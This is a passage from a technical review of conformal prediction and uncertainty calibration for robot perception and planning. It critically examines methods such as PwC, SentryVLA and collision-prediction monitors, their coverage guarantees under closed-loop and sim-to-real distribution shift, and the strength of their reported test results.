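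The way the system selects plans causes another problem. When parking a car in the simplest environment, it samples 1,344 candidate plans per planning cycle and favours those with good predicted outcomes. The 95% figure applies to plans like those in the calibration data, but a plan selected for its good prediction may be less reliable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the selected plan must itself satisfy exchangeability. Label sets avoid this problem because they describe the scene, not the outcome of a particular plan.

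### Policies that turn images directly into movements

Vision-language-action models have no obvious place to separate perception from decisions, because they produce no list of objects that engineers could calibrate or replace with a correct one.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) adds two scores to such a model without retraining it. For the first, the model proposes ten movements, and a small network predicts how far each would deviate from an expert's. A conformal correction turns each prediction into an upper limit that holds for 90% of sampled movements. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest predicted deviation. The second score measures how far the model's internal state is from its usual states in demonstrations, and the robot can pause if the distance is too great.

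These scores distinguish risky movements from unusual situations, which is not the same as separating perceptual from decision uncertainty. Poor light, a strange instruction or an odd arm position could each make the internal state unusual. A large predicted deviation could come from a misreading or a bad choice.

Choosing among the ten movements raised the success rate of the $\pi_0$ model from 56% to 73% on simulated object-handling tasks. Calibration didn't contribute to this gain, because the conformal correction adds the same amount to every movement's score, so it leaves their order unchanged. The 90% guarantee applies to a single sampled movement, not to the lowest-scoring of ten.

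The state monitor has no coverage guarantee, but it gave useful warnings on a physical arm. Lyu and colleagues ran the arm near the edge of its reach, where it triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials without the monitor. In 20 trials with the monitor, the monitor halted the arm early in 16, and the arm triggered a protective stop in the other four.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace uncertainty to a particular input. It scores how unfamiliar each input is by comparing the model's internal representation of that input, before the model mixes the inputs, with those from its training demonstrations. It then tests whether changed inputs score higher than unchanged ones. In the table, 0.50 means no better than guessing and 1.00 means perfect detection.

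| Change before the robot starts | Main camera score | Wrist camera score | Instruction score | Robot state score | Score from the mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wrist camera image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reported arm position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Instruction names objects that are absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

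The last row resembles the passenger's request to turn at a traffic light that doesn't exist. The instruction and the scene are each familiar and only their combination is wrong, so the problem can't be detected from any single input. A score computed after the model mixes the inputs detects it, but these scores are worse at identifying which input is at fault. For example, blacking out the wrist camera also raised the score for the mixed representation of the instruction, with a detection rate of 0.94.

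The sources of uncertainty also become harder to separate as the robot moves. When Keller and colleagues switched to another task's instruction partway through a run, the camera and robot state scores rose too, because the robot moved differently and reached unfamiliar views. A bad decision can therefore lead to perceptual uncertainty a few seconds later.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause failure. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera score without any observed loss of success. The method also doesn't guarantee an error rate. To measure how much an unfamiliar input harms performance, engineers can keep the scene the same and change only the input. In these simulations, the model succeeded 79% of the time with normal inputs and never with the wrist camera blacked out. The model therefore depends on the wrist image, but this result doesn't show whether, without that image, it misread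 the scene or read it correctly and moved badly.

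## Does the guarantee survive when the robot moves or the setting changes?

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that a new scene is like one more draw from the calibration set. A robot can break this assumption in two ways. Its movements determine what its camera sees next, so any change to its perception or planning also changes the images it receives. It may also work in a place unlike the one where engineers calibrated it, such as a real road instead of a simulator.

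### How a robot changes its own inputs

Suppose engineers send a robot through furnished rooms and compare the boxes its detector draws around chairs with the chairs' true positions. They then calculate how much to enlarge the boxes to enclose the chairs in 90% of the images. The enlarged boxes make the robot steer wider around the chairs, so it sees them from new distances and angles. The 90% figure applies only to the old routes, and the detector may make larger errors on the new ones. Recalibrating with images from the new routes may not fix this, because it changes the boxes and the routes again.

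Dixit, Mei and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024). Statisticians study a related problem called feedback covariate shift, in which the new distribution depends on which calibration data the engineers happened to draw. In standard covariate shift, the new distribution is fixed in advance (*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, 2024).

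### One room as one calibration example

Dixit and colleagues' method, PwC, avoids the problem by calibrating over every viewpoint the robot might choose. They simulated 400 rooms, each eight metres square with one to five chairs, and ran a pretrained detector called 3DETR from 2,000 sampled positions. Each room counts as one calibration example. Its nonconformity score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose every visible chair from every position:

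$$U_i = \min\{\, q : A_{s,i} \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \text{ for every viewpoint } s \,\}.$$

Here $A_{s,i}$ is the space taken up by the chairs visible from viewpoint $s$ in room $i$, $B_{s,i}$ is the space inside the detector's boxes, and $\Delta_q$ extends each box by $q$ on every side. The engineers then compute the usual conformal threshold from the 400 scores and extend all boxes by that amount. As in KnowNo, they calibrate at a slightly stricter level so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set.

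This score also counts missed objects, which a score for each detected object leaves out. If the detector draws no box around a chair, another box has to grow until it covers that chair, which gives the room a high score. If the detector draws no boxes at all, no enlargement can cover the chair, so the score is infinite.

The score is the worst case over the sampled viewpoints, so the guarantee holds whichever of them the robot visits. With a target of 85%, the enlarged boxes will enclose the visible chairs from every sampled viewpoint in at least 85% of new rooms. Engineers can therefore use any planner that stays within known free space, and can replace it without recalibrating. The planner has to treat hidden areas as unknown and allow for the robot's braking distance.

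If PwC's guarantee holds in a room, it holds for every look there, so repeated looks don't weaken it the way they do when a robot accepts the first reading that passes a threshold. In such a room, a chair in view from two positions lies inside the enlarged boxes from both, and so inside their overlap. The robot keeps only the overlap and treats the rest of both boxes as free. Large boxes therefore shrink within a few looks, and the robot can use gaps that seemed closed at first.

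The guarantee covers only the 2,000 sampled positions, although the robot also takes pictures from points between them. The detector's errors probably change little over such short distances, but the proof doesn't show this.

### Simulated rooms and a four-legged robot

Dixit and colleagues compared PwC with a version calibrated on the average error over rooms and viewpoints. With a target of 85%, that version enlarges boxes by only a few centimetres, because most views need almost no correction. But a robot sees a room from many positions, and one bad view can cause a collision.

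In 100 new simulated rooms, PwC had no collisions. Dixit and colleagues varied the permitted rate of misdetection, which they define as marking any part of an obstacle as free space during a run. At every setting, PwC stayed within the limit and the average version exceeded it.

They tested closed-loop shift directly by changing how heavily the planner weighted the remaining distance to the goal. The last column shows how much the positions the robot visited differed from those sampled for calibration.

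| Calibration and planner weight | Runs with a collision | Runs with a misdetection | Difference from calibration positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, weight 1 | 14% | 54% | 2.09 |
| Average error, weight 10 | 2% | 64% | 2.72 |
| PwC, weight 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| PwC, weight 10 | 0% | 2% | 2.04 |

One planner setting changed the average version's collision rate by a factor of seven. Collisions fell while misdetections rose, so a low collision rate with one planner doesn't show that perception is well calibrated. The robot may not have driven through the space it misjudged.

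The physical test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 30 layouts of four to eight real chairs. PwC enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while the average version enlarged them by 0.02 metres. The robot was safe in 90% of trials with PwC, against a target of 85%. With the average version, it misjudged occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The PwC figure comes from 27 safe trials out of 30, so the true safety rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The difference from the average version is still much too large to be chance. The guarantee also did not formally apply, because the calibration rooms were simulated and contained fewer chairs. Dixit and colleagues reduced the gap between simulated and real rooms by using digital models of real furniture.

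Large boxes can keep the robot from its goal. Enlarging the boxes around chairs 1.8 metres apart leaves a gap of about 0.4 metres, and in simulation the robot reached slightly fewer goals with PwC than with the less cautious methods. Dixit and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the detector on some of the rooms and calibrating on the rest. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached 94% of its goals. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached 76%.

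PwC also assumes that obstacles stay still. A person could walk into space that the robot has already marked as free, and the robot never removes that mark.

### When people react to the robot

Pedestrians respond to the car. If engineers calibrate predictions of a pedestrian's path while the car drives slowly, the pedestrian may behave differently when the car follows a faster plan. Covering every viewpoint doesn't help, because the scene itself depends on the plan.

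Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the plan in small steps and add a margin for each change. The car keeps a safety radius $r_j$ around the pedestrian's predicted path. After running the current plan many times, the engineers compute the conformal threshold $q_j$ of the prediction errors. The next radius must satisfy

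$$r_{j+1} \geq q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$ is the size of the change in the plan and $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. The plan depends on the radius, so both sides of the inequality contain the unknown. If a change in radius moves the pedestrian by at most a fraction $\kappa$ of that change, and $q_j$ is no larger than the current radius, the smallest safe choice is

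$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

For example, with a current radius of two metres, a measured threshold of one metre and $\kappa = 0.5$, the next radius is 1.33 metres. Going straight to one metre would ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan.

In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, this method kept its coverage while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage fell to nearly zero. When the robot recalibrated each time without the margin, coverage also fell to nearly zero at first but recovered once the plan stopped changing.

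The method needs a starting radius that is already safe and a valid limit on how strongly people react, which would be hard to establish on a real street. The simulation also ran each plan 1,000 times before changing it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that respond to feedback as the robot moves.

### From a simulator to the road

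PwC and the pedestrian method both need calibration data from the kind of place where the robot will work. Bhatt and colleagues calibrated in the Carla simulator and used the scores on real streets. They acknowledge that the simulated and real data must be identically distributed for this to work, and offer a quantile-quantile plot as evidence.

A quantile-quantile plot pairs each quantile of one set with the same quantile of the other, such as median with median. If the points lie on the diagonal, the distributions match. Bhatt and colleagues plotted CLIP's confidence in its correct predictions on simulated images against that on real ones. Because the points lay close to the diagonal, they concluded that the two datasets are identically distributed.

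The conclusion doesn't follow, because the plot leaves out every error. Suppose CLIP reads 95% of objects correctly in the simulator and only 60% on the road, with the same spread of confidence among the correct readings. The points would lie on the diagonal. Suppose also that misread objects always get worse nonconformity scores than correctly read ones. A threshold set for 90% coverage in the simulator then keeps the right label for 90 of the 95 objects in every 100 that CLIP reads correctly. On the road, it keeps the right label for the same proportion of the 60 that CLIP reads correctly, so coverage falls to about 57%.

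Adding the errors to the plot would not show that the images match either, since very different images can produce the same confidence. But coverage doesn't require matching images, only that the true label's nonconformity score has the same distribution in both settings across all objects. Bhatt and colleagues could have plotted that score for the road images if they had the labels, which they also needed to identify the correct predictions.

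A direct check would be simpler. Engineers would label a fresh sample of road scenes, including objects the detector missed. They would then apply the simulator's threshold unchanged and count how often the prediction sets contain the right labels. For the perception score, they would count how often the system accepts a wrong reading. As in calibration, each scene should contribute one result.

The check needs a fairly large sample. Bhatt and colleagues tested their planner on 50 real scenes. If the prediction sets contained the correct answer in 45 of those 50, true coverage could still be as low as about 80%, at 95% confidence. If they did so in 450 of 500, the lower bound would rise above 87%. Engineers who have that many labelled road scenes could also recalibrate on some of them and avoid the transfer problem.

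The plot covers only CLIP, so the decision score would need its own check. Bhatt and colleagues also cite the fine-tuned planner's high compliance with the driving rules on real scenes as evidence of transfer. This suggests the planner's skill carried over, but a good planner can still have a badly calibrated score.

### Navigation in unfamiliar buildings

*ENCP*, which calibrates on the worst score from each route, also measures coverage when a robot moves to new buildings. The score at each step is the nonconformity score of the correct action divided by $2 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the model's highest action probability. This loosens the cutoff when the model is unsure.

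The guarantee held almost exactly when calibration and test routes came from the same pool. Over 300 random splits, the average share of routes with the right action in every prediction set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target in all settings. When calibration used buildings the models had seen in training and the test used other buildings, only one of six combinations of model and dataset exceeded the whole-route target. The models were probably more accurate in the familiar buildings, which would make the thresholds too strict.

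ENCP met its target in every setting only when coverage was measured as the average share of steps covered. This is an easier measure, since a route with one miss in ten steps still counts as 90% covered. For the DUET model with a 90% target, ENCP covered 96.5% of steps with an average of 6.7 actions per set, while calibrating on individual steps covered 85.4% with 2.6 actions.

A robot can ask for help when the set is large. In a simulation with an assistant who always knew the right action, DUET's success rate rose from 71.2% to 91.1% when it asked about every set of more than eight actions, which meant asking 32.3% of the time. When it asked about every set of more than one action, it succeeded 98.8% of the time and asked 68.7% of the time.

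The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these assisted routes because each correction takes the robot to places it would not have reached alone, which is another case of closed-loop shift. KnowNo avoids this shift because its calibration tasks already follow the correct actions.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If engineers know how the new setting differs, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by the likelihood ratio

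$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common input } x \text{ is in the new setting}}{\text{how common input } x \text{ is in the calibration setting}}.$$

The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches the target, with the new input's weight assigned to an infinite score.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration scenes are in daylight and ten are at night, but the robot will work at night half the time. Suppose every night scene also scores higher than every daylight scene. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest night score. It covers nearly all daylight scenes but only about one night scene in eleven, so coverage in use is about 55%. Reweighting gives each daylight scene a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night scene a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. This raises the threshold to the ninth smallest of the ten night scores and coverage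 to about 91%.

However, the threshold is less stable because it now depends mainly on ten scenes. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 100 to 36.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% without a shift. It fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create a shift, and returned to 90.8% when they used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift.

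Reweighting guarantees the usual average coverage if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same and engineers know the likelihood ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio can be high-dimensional and must be exact or well approximated. That requirement is a serious obstacle for camera images, which contain millions of pixel values.

Reweighting also requires the calibration data to include everything that can occur in the new setting. A real camera never produces an image identical to a Carla rendering, so weighting by pixels can't correct Bhatt and colleagues' calibration set. Engineers could weight by a few features such as light and traffic, but this works only if simulated and real scenes with the same features have the same distribution of scores.

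Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant for label shift, where the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. It would suit a move to a city with more pedestrians and fewer trucks.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Engineers who can't describe the shift may still be able to put an upper bound on its size. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most $\rho$, coverage falls by at most $\rho$, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves for its own setting. Calibrating for 95% coverage therefore keeps coverage at or above 90% under a shift of up to 0.05.

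This approach soon fails as shifts grow. In the night-driving example, the share of night scenes rises from 10% to 50%, a distance of 0.4. A threshold calibrated for 90% coverage then guarantees only 50%, and stricter calibration can restore the 90% guarantee only by keeping every answer.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use other distance measures that also account for how far the scores move. They add a margin to the conformal threshold large enough for any shift within a radius $r$, so the guarantee holds for each new run in any setting within that radius. But they point out that $r$ is unknown without prior knowledge, so engineers have to estimate it from some data in the new setting or treat it as a safety margin to tune.

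To keep the margin small, Rahaman and colleagues train a generative model to produce calibration scores for current conditions, which the robot identifies from something it can observe, such as traffic density. The margin has to cover only the difference between the generated scores and the real ones. They tested this in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, across ten settings increasingly different from the original. When the robot planned its whole path at the start, fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations, and generated scores without the margin led to some. With both generated scores and the margin, the robot met the 90% target in every setting.

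The robot had fewer collisions when it replanned as it moved, even where coverage had dropped. A planner that reacts quickly can therefore make a failed guarantee harder to notice from collisions alone, as in Dixit and colleagues' test of planner weights.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

A robot can also correct its threshold as it works. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced this approach, and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a simple version. After each decision the system learns the right answer and updates the threshold:

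$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \varepsilon).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so one miss in ten steps produces no net change.

This works for any sequence of data, however it shifts. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 keeps every answer, so it can't miss, and a threshold below 0 keeps none. The threshold therefore never moves far outside that range. Since it moves in proportion to the excess of misses over the target, that excess can't be more than $(1+\eta)/\eta$, which is 21 misses in this example. Over 1,000 decisions, the miss rate stays within 2.1 percentage points of 10%. Over 100 decisions, the bound is 21 points, which guarantees very little.

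The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any particular moment. If the threshold is 0.50 when a car enters a dark tunnel, the system could miss the right answer 12 times in a row before the threshold passes 1. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods that hold even if engineers don't know the size of the shift, but interpreting them as limits on coverage requires a further smoothness assumption.

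Constant adjustment also makes coverage fluctuate from one decision to the next, even when nothing has changed. A perfectly calibrated system with a 10% error rate would make about 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, give or take 30 by chance. A rule that allows only 21 more or fewer has to correct for chance variation, which causes the fluctuations. Gui and colleagues proved that they are unavoidable when the permitted excess of errors grows more slowly than the square root of the number of decisions. With a looser limit, an algorithm can use ordinary conformal thresholds and override them only when the error count is about to exceed the limit.

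The hardest requirement for a robot to meet is learning the right answer after every decision. A car can predict where a pedestrian will be in one second, then check the prediction against where they went. But it usually can't check whether a shape in the shadows was a pedestrian or a post. A closer view may settle the question, but that answer comes from the same detector, and a pedestrian the detector never detects isn't counted as an error.

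## Does calibrated uncertainty make robots safer in tests?

The conditions for a conformal guarantee rarely hold exactly on real streets or in real kitchens. A calibrated score could still make a robot safer there, but only tests can show whether it does. A convincing test would run the same robot with and without the calibrated score and count how often each version causes harm. Most published tests instead score written plans or recorded runs, or change several things at once.

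### Fifty driving scenes

Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 800 images from the Carla simulator and tested it on 50 real driving scenes from their own ground robot and nuScenes, a public dataset recorded from cars. The model checker tested the planner's plans for these scenes against the ten driving rules. All three planners in the table used active sensing.

| Planner | Average compliance with the rules | Standard deviation |
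|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned on checked plans, without the perception filter | 0.933 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on checked plans, with the perception filter | 0.959 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning on plans that the model checker had approved raised compliance by 61.7 percentage points, and the perception filter added another 2.6. About 96% of the total gain therefore came from fine-tuning, which requires neither uncertainty score. The same checker also graded the test, so a large gain is to be expected.

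Comparing planners trained with and without the filter is the only controlled test of separating the two uncertainties. Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned two identical copies of the planner, excluding training images with a low perception score for one copy. In the scene where the untuned planner tried to turn right at a nonexistent stop sign, the planner trained without the filter correctly detected no stop sign but directed the car to move forward, despite the red light and the pedestrians. The planner trained with the filter directed the car to wait for the green light and then turn right.

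In their abstract, Bhatt and colleagues report a 5% higher task success rate and up to 40% less variability. Elsewhere in the paper they write "up to 5%", which is probably the largest gap at any point during training, since the gap in the table is 2.6 points. The figure also measures compliance with the rules rather than completion of the task. The standard deviation in the table fell by 48%, more than the 40% in the abstract. Any rise in the pass rate would produce part of that fall, because pass rates vary less as they approach 100%. For 50 independent scenes, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.035 at a pass rate of 0.933 and 0.028 at 0.959, a fall of 21%.

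On 50 scenes, a difference of 2.6 percentage points is about 1.3 plans. A planner that complied in 48 of 50 scenes could have a true compliance rate from about 86% to more than 99%. Bhatt and colleagues also trained only one planner with each method, so the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

Even if the filter helps, the test can't show that calibration is the reason. The perception score rises as the second-highest class probability falls, so requiring a score of at least 0.7 is the same as capping that raw probability, which engineers could have done without conformal prediction. A fairer test would compare the filter with one that removes the same number of images at random.

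The effect of active sensing on compliance is unknown, because Bhatt and colleagues give no compliance figure for any planner without it. Since active sensing takes new images until one passes the perception threshold, the results also don't show how either fine-tuned planner handles an unclear scene.

### Blocking the last bad plans

The fine-tuned planner still broke a rule in four of the 50 scenes. All four plans had a decision score below 0.7, so the robot would not have carried them out. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the decision threshold cut violations from 8% to 0%.

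At most 46 plans remained after the threshold blocked those four. If none of $n$ plans breaks a rule, the highest violation rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 46 plans,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/46} \approx 0.063.$$

A true violation rate of about 6% is therefore compatible with the result.

Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many good plans the threshold blocked, so the score is hard to judge. If the threshold blocked 25 of the 50 plans, a score unrelated to compliance would catch all four bad ones about one time in 18. If it blocked only the four bad plans, that chance would be about one in 230,000.

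The average decision score suggests that the threshold blocked few good plans. A score can't exceed 1, and every blocked plan scores at least 0.3 below that. This planner averaged 0.955. If that average covers the same 50 plans, their total shortfall is 2.25, so at most seven plans were blocked, and no more than three of those were good. In that case, the score probably did identify the bad plans. However, the two results may come from different runs, because four violations in 50 scenes means 92% compliance, not 95.9%.

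A cutoff on raw confidence could have blocked the same plans. The decision score never falls as raw confidence rises, so any threshold on the score corresponds to a threshold on raw confidence. Calibration only sets that threshold. The result is therefore evidence that the fine-tuned planner's confidence ranks its plans well.

These figures come from a program that judged text the planner wrote about images, so none of them measures collisions. Bhatt and colleagues also show examples of successful runs in the simulator and on a real ground robot, and of a robot arm dropping a block into a bowl after calibration on 622 tabletop images. They don't report how often such runs fail.

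### Cars that share what they see

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, uses calibrated perception in simulated traffic, where connected cars share information about vehicles hidden from view. Each car detects objects with YOLOv9 and calibrates its confidence in them with the same formula as the perception score. When several cars report the same object, the planning car keeps the highest confidence, a step called fusion. GPT-4o then makes a high-level decision, such as whether to merge onto a highway.

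The full system also communicates only with cars that are within 50 metres and heading towards the planning car's goal. The table gives averages over four scenarios in Carla, including highway merges and junctions. The infraction score starts at 100% and falls with each traffic violation.

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score | Data sent (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 48.9% | 39.7% | 62% | none |
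| Messages from all cars, no fusion | 52.4% | 79.6% | 65% | 89 |
| Messages from all cars, with fusion | 78.8% | 87.2% | 90% | 89 |
| Full system plus camera images | 69.5% | 88.3% | 78% | 33,600 |
| Full system | 80.3% | 89.2% | 90% | 33 |

In four of the five rows, the driving score is close to the route completed multiplied by the infraction score. In the row for no communication, that product is only about 25%, so at least one of the figures may be wrong. The headline gain of 31 points over no communication is therefore uncertain.

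Fusion raised the driving score by 26.4 points, mainly because the cars committed fewer violations. But no version fused messages by raw confidence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Combining duplicate reports may have helped by giving GPT-4o a clearer description of the traffic. The sample prompt for highway merging gives a perception confidence for each vehicle, but its five rules for deciding whether to merge involve only lanes, distances and speeds.

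Keeping the highest confidence also has the same weakness as looking again until a reading passes, because each extra car is another chance for a high-confidence mistake.

Selecting partners raised GPT-4o's average confidence in its decisions from 0.44 to 0.78 but raised the driving score by only 1.5 points. Its clearest benefit was a 63% reduction in the data sent. The paper's headline claim of a 61% reduction in decision uncertainty is also based on this confidence, which rose from 0.43 without communication to 0.78 in the full system. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the planner was right more often. Bhatt and colleagues use the raw token probability, though they mention that conformal prediction could calibrate it.

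In tests with other models, this confidence was only loosely related to driving performance. Communication increased the confidence of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 by nearly the same amount (0.42 and 0.40 on a logarithmic scale), but their driving scores were 64.7% and 80.3%.

The most direct safety result is a fourfold increase in the distance between vehicles in a near miss, but it comes from a single scenario. Across nine scenarios, the full system had an average driving score of 84.2%. The paper doesn't give scores for the other versions on those nine.

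### Flagging paths that lead to a collision

A more direct approach is to predict collisions and calibrate the prediction. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a multimodal model a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. They labelled a path unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the Carla simulator caused a collision. The scenarios involved hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls.

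Marques and colleagues compute a separate threshold from the unsafe examples, so the guarantee limits how many dangerous paths the monitor misses:

$$P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{unsafe}) \leq 0.1.$$

For safety, this is far more useful than the decision score's limit on discarded good plans.

The full method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict collisions from the model's internal state rather than from its answer. It also adjusts the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration scenes. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 15,321 video frames from scenarios not in the calibration data.

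| Method | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Raw confidence, with a cutoff based on the 90% target | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Raw confidence, calibrated | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Probe, calibrated without adjusting to the scene | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |

Without calibration, the model missed more than 95% of the dangerous paths. Calibrating its raw confidence fixed this only by flagging almost everything. The probe made the score more informative. Adjusting the threshold to each scene then increased detections by 12 points and false alarms by 24, so part of the benefit of this adjustment came from flagging more paths overall.

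About 16% of the test paths were unsafe. The published rates imply that roughly one alarm in four was correct and that about 4% of the paths that raised no alarm were unsafe. A car that followed this monitor would take far fewer dangerous paths, but it would also reject half of the safe ones. The test can't show how this would affect collisions over a complete journey, because the monitor never changed how the car drove.

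The frames also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all the data came from 90 simulated drives in 30 scenarios and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration and test scenarios may not be exchangeable. The 89.6% result is close to the target but gives little assurance about new kinds of hazard.

The monitor's single score also doesn't show whether an alarm comes from a misread scene or a badly chosen path.

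### Does high uncertainty predict failure?

An uncertainty score can help a robot avoid failure only if it is higher in runs that will fail. In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on 300 simulated navigation tasks. They sorted the runs from most to least certain, calculated the failure rate among the most certain runs at every possible cutoff, and averaged these rates, so lower averages are better.

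| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GroundControl | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Variety of actions taken | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Random order | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Conformal baseline | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The conformal baseline did worse than random order, probably because it predicts the wrong quantity. It extrapolates the robot's distance to the goal from the previous two distances and treats the prediction error as uncertainty. A robot that is stuck against a wall stays at the same distance, so the prediction is perfect and the robot appears certain. The result is weak evidence about conformal methods that calibrate a planner's choice of action, but it shows that adding a conformal procedure to an arbitrary score doesn't make the score a useful warning.

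GroundControl's own ranking was nearly perfect, but its score partly measures success itself. A run succeeds if the robot ends within one metre of the goal, and a quarter of the score depends on how much of the original distance remains at the end. Darabi and colleagues calculated the scores after the runs finished. They suggest that a score calculated during a run could trigger a recovery action, but they didn't test this. A robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar home also wouldn't know its distance to the goal.

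Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a score that a robot could compute while it works. They made small random changes to the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The score is high when the changed versions propose very different movements, which should indicate that the training data contain little information about what to do in the current situation.

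Conformal prediction on successful runs sets the alarm threshold, so at most 5% of new successful runs under the same conditions should raise a false alarm. The threshold doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. The 5% limit also doesn't apply when conditions change, which is when failures are most likely.

In 6,000 simulated runs with changed objects, positions or surroundings, the chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one averaged 87% over 12 sets of tasks. In one set, where the objects had been moved, it was only 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

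Lee and Har then trained a physical arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it 50 times with a black cup. It failed 20 times. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 86% of the time, but a simpler detector, which measures how unfamiliar the model's internal representation is, reached 95%. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may be a better sign of failure in a test with only one task. Their own alarm came, on average, about halfway through the failed runs it detected. They scored recorded data, so the alarm was not used to stop the arm.

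### Warnings that arrive in time

A correct alarm can still come too late for the robot to brake. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, using 25 recorded runs of mobile robots moving indoors and through outdoor crowds. They asked three open-weight models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, to classify the situation in each video frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. "Unsafe" meant that the robot touched a person or obstacle or came closer than a set limit, which was 0.35 to 0.6 metres depending on the robot.

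No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, which on its own would hide this failure almost completely. Answering "safe" every time would have given 71.6%.

The models did better at detecting danger as it developed. Farooq and colleagues counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and two of the configurations they tested warned before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. That figure overstates their usefulness, since a model that warned constantly would warn before all 86.

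Farooq and colleagues therefore also checked the timing. With reaction time, braking time and a safety margin, the robot needs a warning at least

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{brake}} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

before the event. They called a warning actionable if it came no more than five seconds earlier than this. The best configuration gave actionable warnings for 19 events, or 22%. For the others, it warned too early 49 times and too late 11 times, and it missed seven.

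Counting those 49 as failures is strict, because a very early warning might still help a robot that can slow down. But a robot that slows down long before every possible danger would take much longer to finish its work.

The models' raw confidence did not consistently indicate whether they were right. Qwen2.5-VL's confidence was higher for correct answers at every setting. InternVL gave the most actionable warnings, but its confidence was often higher when it was wrong. With the longest sequences of images, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was about −0.5. A robot that acted only on InternVL's most confident answers could therefore do worse than one that did not use confidence.

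Farooq and colleagues didn't use conformal prediction. Conformal prediction could set thresholds that limit how many unsafe events go unflagged, but because the score ranks unsafe events so poorly, it would have to raise many alarms. The models they tested are also small and older than the best available in late 2026, so the results don't show what a current frontier model could do.

### Tests on physical robots

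PwC, Dixit and colleagues' method for enlarging the boxes around obstacles, has the clearest evidence of fewer collisions in physical tests, but it doesn't address decision uncertainty.

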